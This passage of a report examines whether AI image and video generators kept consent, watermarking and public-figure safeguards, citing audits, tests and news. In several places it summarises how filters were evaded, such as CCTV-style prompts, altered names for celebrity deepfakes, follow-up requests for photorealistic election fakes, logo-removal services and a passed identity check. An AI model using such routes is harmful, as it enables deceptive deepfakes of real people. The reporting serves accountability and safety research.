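Protection against the most harmful videos also came to depend more on the filters. In OpenAI's tests at launch, Sora 2's filters missed 1.6% of the unsafe sexual videos that used someone's likeness. While the upload block was in place, most attempts to make such a video from a stranger's photo should have failed before reaching those filters. OpenAI did not publish a comparable miss rate for the tighter filters it later applied to videos made from photographs. If AI Engineering's experience was typical,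 those filters were strict enough to work almost like the old block, but they also refused many people who had permission.

The person in an uploaded photo also had fewer rights than the owner of a Sora character. The owner could withdraw permission and see every video made with the character, but OpenAI mentioned no equivalent for the person in the photo, who might not have a Sora account or ever learn that the video existed. Protection was weaker still for DALL·E 2, because the September 2022 email cited a consent rule in the policy but mentioned no step where users had to confirm they had consent.

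The rules for children loosened the most. The first Sora rejected any request to animate a photo that appeared to show someone under 18. It relied on a classifier that missed 34 of 1,589 (about 2%) realistic pictures of children in OpenAI's test. By March 2026 Sora accepted photographs of children, with stricter filters than for adults. A consent box makes little sense for a small child, and OpenAI's page did not mention a parent's permission.

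All this can be read more favourably. OpenAI never presented the waitlist or the likeness pilot as permanent, and a preview that never ended would suggest that the company had learned nothing it could use. DALL·E 2's waitlist fits this reading fairly well, because OpenAI published an early violation rate, reported changes to its filters and told users about each expansion. OpenAI also learned from talking to users how the face block disadvantaged people such as the surgeon's patients.

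The other cases fit less well. OpenAI stopped asking testers to keep realistic faces private before it had announced a remedy for the bias it had cited. It also opened Sora 2 to people without invitation codes after only 29 days, and did not report what it had learned. OpenAI never said in advance what it needed to learn from a preview before lifting a restriction, so outsiders can't tell whether it was acting on what it had learned or responding to competitors. AI Engineering attributed the return of photo uploads to pressure from Seedance 2.0, a rival video generator from ByteDance. OpenAI credited stronger guardrails, and both explanations may be true.

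The attestation rule also did not last long enough to reveal much. Sora closed 34 days after OpenAI's March page and, if the January report was right, no more than 90 days after the rule began.

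## Have watermarks and provenance marks been kept?

Companies have mostly kept the hidden marks they promised but dropped the visible ones or made them optional. By late 2026, OpenAI put a visible mark on its images only if the user asked for one, and Google let users in most countries switch its mark off. Both companies also hid more marks in their files than they had two years earlier. Hidden marks help viewers only if somebody checks for them, and reporters found that the chatbots and social platforms they tested often didn't.

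### The visible mark becomes optional

DALL·E 2 stamped a strip of coloured squares in the bottom right corner of each picture. The strip had gone by 2025, when Rijsbosch and colleagues found no visible mark on images from ChatGPT. OpenAI's current image tools add no visible mark by default, and the company tells users who want one to ask for it in the prompt, according to its help page on provenance signals. OpenAI's history of its provenance work, published in May 2026, starts with metadata on DALL·E 3 images in 2024 and doesn't mention the strip. A company that replaces its products every year or two can end a safeguard by leaving it out of the next release.

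The first Sora put a logo on its videos by default. *OpenAI's Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (PetaPixel, December 2024) reported that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download videos without it. Subscribers to the $20 plan could not, but the logo sat in a corner, where anyone could crop it out. The Pro exemption existed at launch, so it was not a later loosening of the safeguard.

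OpenAI promised more for Sora 2 than it had before and made the logo move, but it exempted some Pro downloads and the API. The API preview opened on 6 October 2025, six days after the app, and its videos had no mark. The day before, Bill Peebles had said his team was working on a "clearer and more visible" watermark for videos downloaded from the app. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that Sam Altman gave no specific answer when reporters asked on 6 October how OpenAI would apply safeguards to the API.

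By March 2026 the mark included the creator's name, which may be the improvement Peebles had in mind, but OpenAI no longer promised the mark on every video. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the API's closing date. The Washington Post had found no marks on videos from the API, so unless OpenAI had since added them, people would be able to make unmarked Sora videos for 151 days after the app closed.

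Google first tightened its visible marking and then loosened it. On 30 May 2025, after releasing the Veo 3 video generator, it began adding a visible mark to all videos except those that Ultra subscribers made in Flow, a tool for film-makers. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) presented the mark as an extra step beyond SynthID. In November Google released the image model Nano Banana Pro with a similar rule. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that free users and Pro subscribers got a visible mark, while Ultra subscribers and developers using Google AI Studio did not.

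On 14 August 2026 Google announced that it would let everyone else remove visible watermarks (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The new setting applies to images, videos and songs. Thurrott reported that it would reach the Gemini and Flow apps within days and Google Search soon afterwards. Android Authority's description of the menu suggests that the mark stays on unless users turn it off. By 14 August, Google's visible mark on videos had been compulsory for ordinary subscribers for 441 days.

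Google gave clear notice of this change, and most people may never open the menu. But the people who leave the mark on probably have the least to hide, because anyone passing off an invented video as news has an obvious reason to turn it off.

Before August 2026, both companies sold unmarked output mainly to their highest-paying customers. This has some justification, because advertisers and film-makers need clean footage and a subscriber's payment details make misuse easier to trace. But $200 is unlikely to deter someone who expects to earn more from fraud. Rijsbosch and colleagues found several smaller companies that put a visible mark on images in the free version and removed it for paying users. The mark is then partly an advertisement for the subscription, and the company has a commercial reason to keep it on free users' images only.

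### How long the Sora logo held out

Users were removing Sora 2's logo within a week of its release, so making the logo move delayed them by days at most. 404 Media counted about half a dozen websites offering to remove it, and Altman acknowledged on the sixth day that people were "already finding ways to remove it". Hany Farid told 404 Media that this was predictable, because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier releases.

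Neither Farid nor Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, concluded that OpenAI should give up on visible marks. Tobac called them "the bare minimum". Many people repost a clip unaltered, and viewers of those copies can still tell from the logo that it was made with AI. The logo's usefulness depends on how many copies keep it as a video spreads, and nobody seems to have counted them.

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, measured how much the Sora logo helped chatbots recognize AI-generated videos. Working for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, they generated 20 Sora videos based on claims it had already found to be false. They removed the logo from a copy of each and gave both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, which produced 40 answers per chatbot for each version. They counted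 an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that AI had made it, or declined to answer.

| Chatbot | Failures with the logo | Failures without the logo | Answers admitting that it cannot detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% (38 of 40) | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% (31 of 40) | 10% |

Removing the logo raised the failure rate by 65 percentage points for Grok, 85 for ChatGPT and about 78 for Gemini. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. The test is a weaker measure of how well the chatbots detect AI-generated video in general, because every video was fake. A chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly, and the test didn't measure how often the chatbots mislabel real videos.

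The Sora logo can also fail when it is still in place, because viewers have to know what Sora is to recognize that the video is AI-generated. Grok attributed a marked video about fighter jets to "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist, and a person who had never heard of Sora could make the same mistake. A label such as "made with AI" would not require viewers to know the product.

ChatGPT's result also shows that OpenAI had not connected its chatbot to its own hidden marks. The company told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. A reporter for The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora video that carried C2PA metadata, and ChatGPT replied that it could find none (*ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*). Gemini did much better with Google's own images. NewsGuard removed the visible mark from five Nano Banana Pro pictures, and Gemini identified all five, presumably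 by their SynthID marks. Five pictures are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the contrast with ChatGPT suggests that a hidden mark can replace a visible one if the software people already use looks for it.

### Hidden marks have spread

OpenAI has extended its hidden marks several times. The SynthID watermark it introduced in May 2026 covers images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The API coverage matters most here, because Sora 2's marks had been missing there. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July, and on 5 October it announced that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union. On its help page, OpenAI promises both signals on "supported" images but warns that coverage can vary by product, file type and export method.

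Video is the main gap in this record. In January 2026, The Decoder confirmed that a video downloaded through Sora's own button carried the promised C2PA metadata, but found that users could easily end up with a copy that had none. OpenAI's public checking tool, released in May, handles images and audio but not video, according to an overview of detectors by EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters. Sora has closed, but its videos are still online, and an outsider who finds one without its logo and metadata has no OpenAI tool designed to identify it.

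Google has put SynthID watermarks in its generators' output since 2023, and in November 2025 it began adding C2PA metadata as well. It first added the metadata to images from Nano Banana Pro in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Vertex AI, its service for developers, according to Kohli and Richardson's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025). They reported that over 20 billion items had been marked with SynthID by then. Google's figure had reached 180 billion by October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), an average increase of about half a billion a day. Part of the growth comes from other companies, and the total counts marks when they are created, so it doesn't show how many are still readable.

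When Google made the visible mark optional, it promised that SynthID and C2PA metadata "will always stay embedded". The promise has no end date and no exception for paying customers, so a single Gemini picture that left Google's servers without either mark would break it. The promise is too recent to show that the marks last, since Google made it less than four months before December 2026.

Several other companies adopted SynthID in 2026, including OpenAI, the voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. It also reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA was working with Google to mark videos from NVIDIA's Cosmos models. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, added that support for Apple's models was coming "soon". OpenAI's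 adoption of a competitor's watermark is notable because it makes the mark less dependent on one company's decisions. Sharing a watermark also means that anyone who learns to defeat SynthID can defeat it for all the companies that use it.

Meta chose its own invisible watermark, Content Seal. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues noted that Meta said it used an invisible watermark but did not share the software to detect it, so outsiders could not check the claim. Meta released a public detector in the summer of 2026. According to EBU, Reuters tested it in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Cropping is one of the most common changes people make to a picture before sharing it, so this weakness affects ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks.

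### Who can read a hidden mark?

A hidden mark that only its maker can read does not by itself protect the public. Google was slow to share its detector for SynthID. In May 2025 it had just given early testers access and said it planned to expand access "soon". It opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, 495 days after that statement. Before then, people could check images in the Gemini app from November 2025, and Google later added checks to Search and Chrome.

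The SynthID detector now covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. ElevenLabs is not listed, although Google named it as a partner in May. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reported that Google bars bulk queries. This may make it harder for attackers to practise evading the detector, but it also stops researchers from testing thousands of images to measure how often the mark survives. EBU found that heavy compression or editing could defeat the detector, and that tools claiming to remove SynthID were already in circulation.

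Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human-rights organisation WITNESS checked AI companies' detectors in August 2026, just after laws in California and the EU introduced new requirements. They examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and Grok's maker. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. This was the easiest kind of detection, because each company knew exactly which mark to look for.

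### Fifty generators in one audit

Machine-readable marks are less common across the market than among the best-known companies. Rijsbosch and colleagues, at Maastricht University, audited 50 image generators in 2025 and found such marks in 19 of them (38%). They used Google Search, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website where developers share and run AI models, to find widely used services, and included only those that people in Europe could try for free.

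The team generated at least two images with each service. One prompt asked for "A PhD student" and the other for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a service refused the Trump prompt, the team asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then read each service's documentation and any available code. They checked the images by eye for visible labels, and used software to check them for metadata, C2PA records and two kinds of invisible watermark, Google's and an open-source one that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use.

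| Type of provider | Services | Machine-readable mark | Mark in only some images | Fixed visible label | Visible label that users can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer running its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| App using an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
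| All | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The 38% includes the five services that marked only some of their images. Without them, the share falls to 28%. The team counted visible labels more strictly. Nine services had one, but five of these let users avoid it through a setting or a paid plan, so the audit reports adequate deepfake labelling at the other four (8%). All nine labelled every image the same way, so none had a label specifically for deepfakes.

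Eight out of ten developers that ran their own models put hidden marks in their images, a far higher share than among everyone else. But the marks were often missing when another company built an app on the same model. Many apps that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs produced images in which the team could not find those developers' watermark. The same happened with Sora 2's API. A developer can therefore keep its promise about its own product while other companies release unmarked output from its model.

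Metadata was the most common mark. Twelve services used it, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. Eight services used an invisible watermark, and Google's Gemini used both. The 38% includes services that relied on metadata alone. An ordinary upload can strip metadata, so the figure overstates how many images would still be identifiable after someone posted them.

The audit may also understate marking in other ways. The team could not detect a secret watermark if the company had neither disclosed it nor supplied a detector. Some services had no download button, so the team saved images by other means, which may have removed their metadata. Two images per service are also too few to catch a mark that appears irregularly. Most importantly, the audit covers a single period, before OpenAI added SynthID and Google added C2PA metadata. The team published its software, so anyone could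 repeat the test to see whether the smaller apps have since added marks too.

### What happens when somebody posts the file

Even if a generator's maker marks every file, viewers may not learn that a file is AI-generated, because most people see it on a platform that decides what to display. In The Washington Post's test of eight platforms, only YouTube disclosed that the Sora video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see the words "Altered or synthetic content." The newspaper posted only one video to each platform, so it could show that disclosure failed but not how often it fails.

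Indicator ran a larger version of this test and later repeated it, so its work is some of the best evidence on whether labelling is improving. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

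For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The second set of posts was smaller and may have contained a different mix of tools, which could explain part of the change. But Indicator also found that Google had contributed to the improvement by attaching C2PA metadata more consistently.

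AI Forensics, a European research organisation, looked at posts that already appeared in search results instead of creating its own. It found labels on around half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery and on 23% of those on Instagram, which is about three of only 13 posts. The TikTok figure is higher than either of Indicator's findings would suggest, perhaps because it includes labels that creators added themselves.

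Some labels are missing because companies use different formats. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, did not seem to attach C2PA metadata in March 2026, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard. The chatbot used an older metadata field instead. IPTC, the news media standards body that maintains this field, reported that Instagram used it to recognise some Meta AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Labels can also be missing when companies use the same standard. Pinterest recognised C2PA metadata from OpenAI but not from Google. In each case where recognition failed, the generator had marked the file, but the platform either did not check for the mark or could not read it.

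## Have bans on depicting public figures been kept?

OpenAI blocked its DALL·E image generators from depicting public figures, but lifted the block on 25 March 2025, when ChatGPT began making images with GPT-4o. The new rule let users depict any adult public figure who had not opted out. Midjourney and Microsoft had tightened their restrictions in early 2024, after users and researchers got past their filters.

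### How DALL·E refused

OpenAI first blocked DALL·E 2 from depicting political figures, then extended the block to all public figures from 21 June 2022. That September, OpenAI allowed users to upload faces again but kept the block on public figures. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) nevertheless described the block in the past tense. OpenAI later wrote that it had tried to prevent any image of a public figure throughout the DALL·E series.

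When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in 2023, it used several safeguards against depicting public figures. Its hidden instructions to ChatGPT included "do not create images of politicians or other public figures", according to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* also describes a blocklist of specific people and a classifier that removed pictures of public figures after generation. The classifier was useful because an early version of the model sometimes drew public figures whom users had not named.

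The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reported that, with these measures in place, none of OpenAI's 500 synthetic test prompts produced a public figure. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Red-teamers also found they could get around the protections by asking for a picture in the style of a CCTV video.

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the 2024 US election. The company called such guardrails "especially important in an elections context". The estimate measures demand for these images but doesn't show how many other attempts succeeded.

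Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them to three generators every week for 18 weeks. DALL·E 3 enforced the ban more by rewriting prompts than by refusing them. It blocked only 17%, but OpenAI's software rewrote the rest before generation, and only about 1% of those still contained a politician's name. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for "a Caucasian male politician".

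The refusals were also inconsistent. OpenAI's weekly refusal rate generally stayed between 15% and 20%, but only one of the 400 prompts was refused every week.

### Permission, with a form for objectors

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published with the new generator, sets out the rule that replaced the ban. OpenAI would not block images of adult public figures "at launch". It would apply the same safeguards it used for edits to uploaded photographs of real people, which were meant to stop erotic, hateful and some violent images and instructions for illicit activities. It would also try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

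The ban on all public figures lasted 1,008 days, and OpenAI lifted it 140 days after the election. It said it would monitor how people used the new freedom and adjust the policy if needed, so the words "at launch" allowed it to tighten the rule as well as loosen it further.

OpenAI can't enforce the rule for young public figures with its classifier for recognising children alone, because the classifier examines uploaded photographs. In OpenAI's test, it caught 97% of 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children. But when a user types a young actor's name without uploading a photograph, OpenAI has to catch the request another way, such as by checking the text or the finished image.

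OpenAI disclosed the details of the change in the addendum, where most users would not look. The launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), links to the addendum and includes a paparazzi-style picture of Karl Marx with shopping bags, but it doesn't mention the new rule or the opt-out. It refers to "heightened restrictions" on images of real people, so anyone who read only the post might have thought that OpenAI had become stricter.

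Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, defended the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. The Decoder reported it in *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* as a move from blanket restrictions to an opt-out. The software developer Simon Willison, who had also noticed the passage, called the policy "much more permissive than for DALL-E" in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. Together, these documents show that OpenAI loosened its policy and gave notice that it was doing so.

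In tests from the first days, a refusal to draw a celebrity might have come from DALL·E under the old rule rather than from the new generator. Willison noted that OpenAI was rolling out the new generator gradually, and that some users' requests still went to DALL·E without any sign of it on the screen.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), a page last updated in July 2025, links to the form for opting out. It also forbids users to edit a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. A user therefore needed a senator's permission to alter a photograph of her, but not to generate a new picture from her name.

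### The rule in ChatGPT's later image models

There is no sign that OpenAI has brought back the DALL·E ban, but it is hard to tell how much of the 2025 rule still applies. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, warns of more convincing political and sexual deepfakes of real people and treats them as violations, but it mentions neither a rule for public figures nor the opt-out. In OpenAI's tests of the standard mode, 27 of 3,112 images made from hostile prompts (0.9%) broke the rules and got past the filters. That figure covers all banned content, with no separate rate for images of real people.

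OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, prohibit using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule covers everyone, famous or not, and depends on whether the picture could deceive people. It should allow an obvious cartoon of a president slipping on a banana skin, but not a realistic picture of her taking a bribe. A filter can assess how realistic a picture looks, but it can't check a caption that the user adds later.

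The policy page has a dated list of changes going back to 2021, but no entry mentions public figures, so someone relying on the list would have missed the end of the ban.

OpenAI tightened one related safeguard shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It announced that ChatGPT would produce cartoons instead of photorealistic pictures when an image contained election interference or might discourage people from voting. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested image generators earlier that year and repeated its prompts in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round but consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons in the second. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports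 that, of the six image generators retested, only one company's had really improved.

At least sometimes, a simple follow-up request was enough to replace the cartoon with a photorealistic image. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, describes asking ChatGPT for a CCTV-style picture of someone emptying a backpack of ballots into a bin. ChatGPT drew a cartoon, then made a photorealistic version when he asked for one. A CNET reporter who made the same follow-up request about a different scene was refused. Pearl succeeded on his first try, but two attempts are too few to establish how often the request works.

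These examples show invented people, so they are weak evidence about public figures. NewsGuard tested images of real politicians. In October 2026, OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders.

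Under the DALL·E rule, any picture of a named candidate would have been a filter failure. After March 2025, pictures of candidates were allowed, but deceptive ones could still break the rules. This change may explain much of the gap between NewsGuard's 80% and the 0.9% in OpenAI's Images 2.0 tests. The two used different prompts and possibly different models, and NewsGuard probably counted realistic but false pictures of candidates that OpenAI's filters allow. If so, the filters are laxer than the written ban on confusing people about what is authentic.

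### Who fills in the form?

In March 2025, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out of being depicted. About two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a "flood" of AI-generated depictions of public figures. It said politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could.

An opt-out doesn't protect people who don't know it exists. Only the general rules on sexual, violent and deceptive images protect them, and NewsGuard's results suggest that those rules protect poorly against deception. Celebrities with agents and lawyers are the most likely to find the form. A first-time candidate may be well known enough for the model to draw but have no staff who read OpenAI's policy pages. Jang described the list as open to anyone the models can depict, which is broader than "public figures", but most people could find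 out whether they qualify only by asking ChatGPT for a picture of themselves.

OpenAI describes its opt-out form as covering depiction in general, so a senator who enjoys caricatures but objects to fake photographs has to accept both or refuse both. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI enforces the opt-outs. When ChatGPT refuses to draw someone, the cause could be an opt-out, another filter or chance, and a tester who doesn't know who has opted out can't tell which.

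A default block also has gaps. DALL·E 3's blocklist covered only the public figures OpenAI thought to include, and minor politicians were probably the easiest to overlook. It also prevented harmless satire and educational pictures. But a default block at least makes the company that built the generator do the work of protecting public figures.

In the same addendum, OpenAI introduced a refusal for images in the style of a living artist. Artists did not have to request it, so a painter's style had stronger protection than her face. Six months later, OpenAI also chose a stricter default for video when Sora 2 blocked public figures who had not recorded a cameo. During a dispute over Sora that October, OpenAI said public figures "should ultimately have control over how their likeness is used" (Fortune, 2025).

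### Google, Midjourney, Microsoft and Stability AI

Other companies changed their rules or filters for quite different reasons, and mostly in the direction of more blocking.

| Generator | Before | After | Date | Notice | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: DALL·E, then ChatGPT | No public figures | Adults allowed unless they opt out | 25 March 2025 | Addendum and blog post | False images of candidates in 80% of cases, October 2026 |
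| OpenAI: election scenes in ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons | October 2026 | Updated public post | Consistent cartoons in one retest; one reporter reversed the effect |
| Google Gemini | Filter against named people | No people, then no photorealistic identifiable people | 22 February and 28 August 2024 | Public announcements | No named person in the 2026 tests described here |
| Midjourney | Ban on images meant to influence elections | Block on pictures of Biden and Trump as well | March 2024 | Announced to users at an event | 65% of election test runs succeeded before; one refusal after |
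| Microsoft Designer | Name filter with simple workarounds | Known workarounds closed | January 2024 | Statements to the press | A sister product still made misleading election images |
| Stability AI | Almost no blocking of politicians | Heavy blocking for about four weeks | Late October 2024 | None apparent | Weekly blocking rose to about 64% |

Google introduced image generation in its chatbot on 1 February 2024 with filters intended to avoid pictures of named people. Three weeks later it stopped generating images of people altogether, because Gemini had produced historically inaccurate ones, such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. The pause also blocked all images of public figures for 188 days, though deepfakes were not the reason for it. When Google began restoring the feature on 28 August, starting with paying subscribers, it excluded photorealistic, identifiable individuals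 and all minors. Before the 2024 election it also extended its limits on election queries to Gemini's images.

Google must have relaxed its ban on identifiable people by August 2025, when it was advertising a new Gemini image model for editing photographs of users and their friends and families. That change applied to private photographs, and neither it nor the 2026 tests show how the later models respond to a celebrity's name. Pearl found that Gemini refused his ballot scene outright. Ahmed counted Gemini among the tools that had made convincing fakes easier, but the reason was a missing visible watermark.

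Before Midjourney tightened its filter, its guidelines already banned images meant to influence an election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit, still got election disinformation from it in 65% of test runs, compared with 41% across the four generators it tested. *Midjourney quiets down politics*, by GZERO Media, reported that Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told users after those tests, in March 2024, that the company would have to "put our foot down on it a bit". He said political speech didn't interest him much and he didn't want to spend all his time policing it. When GZERO asked Midjourney for a simple picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, it refused.

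Blocking two names is an easy way to reduce the most obvious abuse in an election year, but it does not cover any other candidate. It is unclear whether Midjourney lifted the block after the vote.

In January 2024, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a generator that ran on DALL·E 3. Designer refused prompts containing Swift's name, but users evaded the filter by adding a word to her name and describing sexual scenes without sexual terms. Within days, Microsoft kept the same rule but strengthened the filters that enforced it, and 404 Media found that the workarounds it had documented no longer worked.

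That fix was narrow. According to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's report that March found that researchers could get misleading election images from four generators, including Microsoft Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's ban on depicting public figures was in force at the time. Results also varied with the request. Michigan Public (2024) reported in August that ChatGPT Plus had refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box.

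Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion models, changed its filter without any apparent change of policy. Greene and colleagues, who retested the filter weekly, found that it blocked almost none of their prompts until two weeks before the 2024 election, when the rate jumped to about 64% within a week. The rate reached 96% for politicians on the presidential tickets, against 31.5% for the others. The heavy blocking ended two weeks after the vote. A tester who checked only in September and December would have found almost no blocking both times.

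## Did consent rules for a person's likeness hold?

OpenAI kept Sora 2's written opt-in rule for all 208 days that the app was open, but in the first weeks users made videos of living actors who had never agreed to appear. The company did not apply the rule to dead people, though it later let their estates object. In July 2026, Meta let users put strangers from public Instagram accounts into generated images without requiring those people to opt in, but it withdrew the feature after three days.

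### How a cameo worked

A cameo worked in five steps.

1. *Recording.* The user made one short video in the Sora app. The app told them to film themselves from several angles and to speak, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). This gave Sora both a face and a voice to copy.
2. *Identity check.* The user had to follow a series of instructions intended to stop people from registering as somebody else. VentureBeat reported that presenters emphasised this protection during the launch livestream.
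3. *Permission.* The owner of the cameo decided who else could use it.
4. *Viewing.* Sora notified owners when somebody used their cameo, as Axios reported at launch. Owners could see every video that included it, even drafts that the other person had not posted.
5. *Revocation.* The owner could withdraw permission or remove any video containing the cameo at any time.

Letting people see drafts that others made with their likeness was an unusually strong protection, because people often learn about a deepfake only after someone has posted it. Axios understood that people could also approve each use of their likeness, but OpenAI mentioned only reviewing, deleting and reporting videos. If OpenAI's description is complete, people could see a video only after it had been made.

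The Verge's *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* reported that some people who let others use their cameo saw videos of themselves shouting racial slurs or found fetish accounts using their likeness. On 5 October 2025, OpenAI added the first extra controls, which let owners write restrictions in their own words. 9to5Mac gave the example of banning a particular word. This approach depended on owners anticipating the abuse and on Sora interpreting the restrictions correctly.

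Some people welcomed strangers' videos of them. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his cameo, and the resulting clips drew more than a billion views in six days, according to Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Paul jokingly threatened to sue, then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI. His case shows that the permissions could work as intended, but few people have as much to gain from such videos.

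### Could someone register another person's face?

All these rights went to whoever Sora's identity check accepted as the person who had made the recording, so they protected people only if the check worked. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it got past the check within 24 hours. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the company succeeded with every person it tried to impersonate, including chief executives and entertainers. Reality Defender's chief executive said "any smart 10th grader" could work out how to do it. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to defeat the check, and that it was continually strengthening Sora.

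Reality Defender has a commercial interest in such findings. Ostrovsky also doesn't say how many people the company tried to impersonate, so the test can't show how often an ordinary impostor would have succeeded. But OpenAI did not dispute the result in its reply. In its system card, OpenAI published error rates for its filters on sexual and violent content but not for the identity check, which its March 2026 safety page doesn't mention.

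An impostor who passed the check would have gained the owner's rights over the cameo as well as the use of the person's face. Sora would have notified the impostor and shown them the drafts, so the real person might never have found out. OpenAI also exempted people with cameos from its public-figure block, so a false cameo of a celebrity could presumably have lifted that block.

### Bryan Cranston and the opt-in rule

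Some users put actors in videos without a cameo. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, discovered that Sora had generated his face and voice without his consent, and he told SAG-AFTRA, the largest American actors' union. On 20 October 2025, 20 days after launch, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union, two talent agencies and an agents' association. In the statement, OpenAI expressed regret for "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). It also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, but set no deadline.

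OpenAI fixed its enforcement of the consent rule but did not change the rule itself. According to the joint statement, OpenAI had required people to opt in from the start. OpenAI also wrote in its launch-day system card that it blocked videos of real people who had not consented through a cameo. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* correctly described the videos as violations of an existing policy. Some coverage made the rule sound new. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced an opt-in policy, and the joint statement itself refers to a "new framework".

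It is hard to tell how well the new guardrails worked. In the joint statement, OpenAI did not describe them or give the share of attempts that got through before and after it added them. Cranston thanked the company for the improvement, which is some evidence that the guardrails worked, since he and his agents had good reason to check. It is weaker evidence that they protect lesser-known actors, whom a filter may not recognise.

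Sean Astin, the union's president, said the opt-in policy "must be durable" and called for legal protections. He had reason to want more than a statement, because OpenAI had promised the same policy three weeks earlier and failed to enforce it.

Cranston also had a union and an agency to take up his complaint, and most people have neither. Private individuals needed such help more once OpenAI began accepting photographs of people on the user's word.

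### Why could users make videos of Martin Luther King Jr.?

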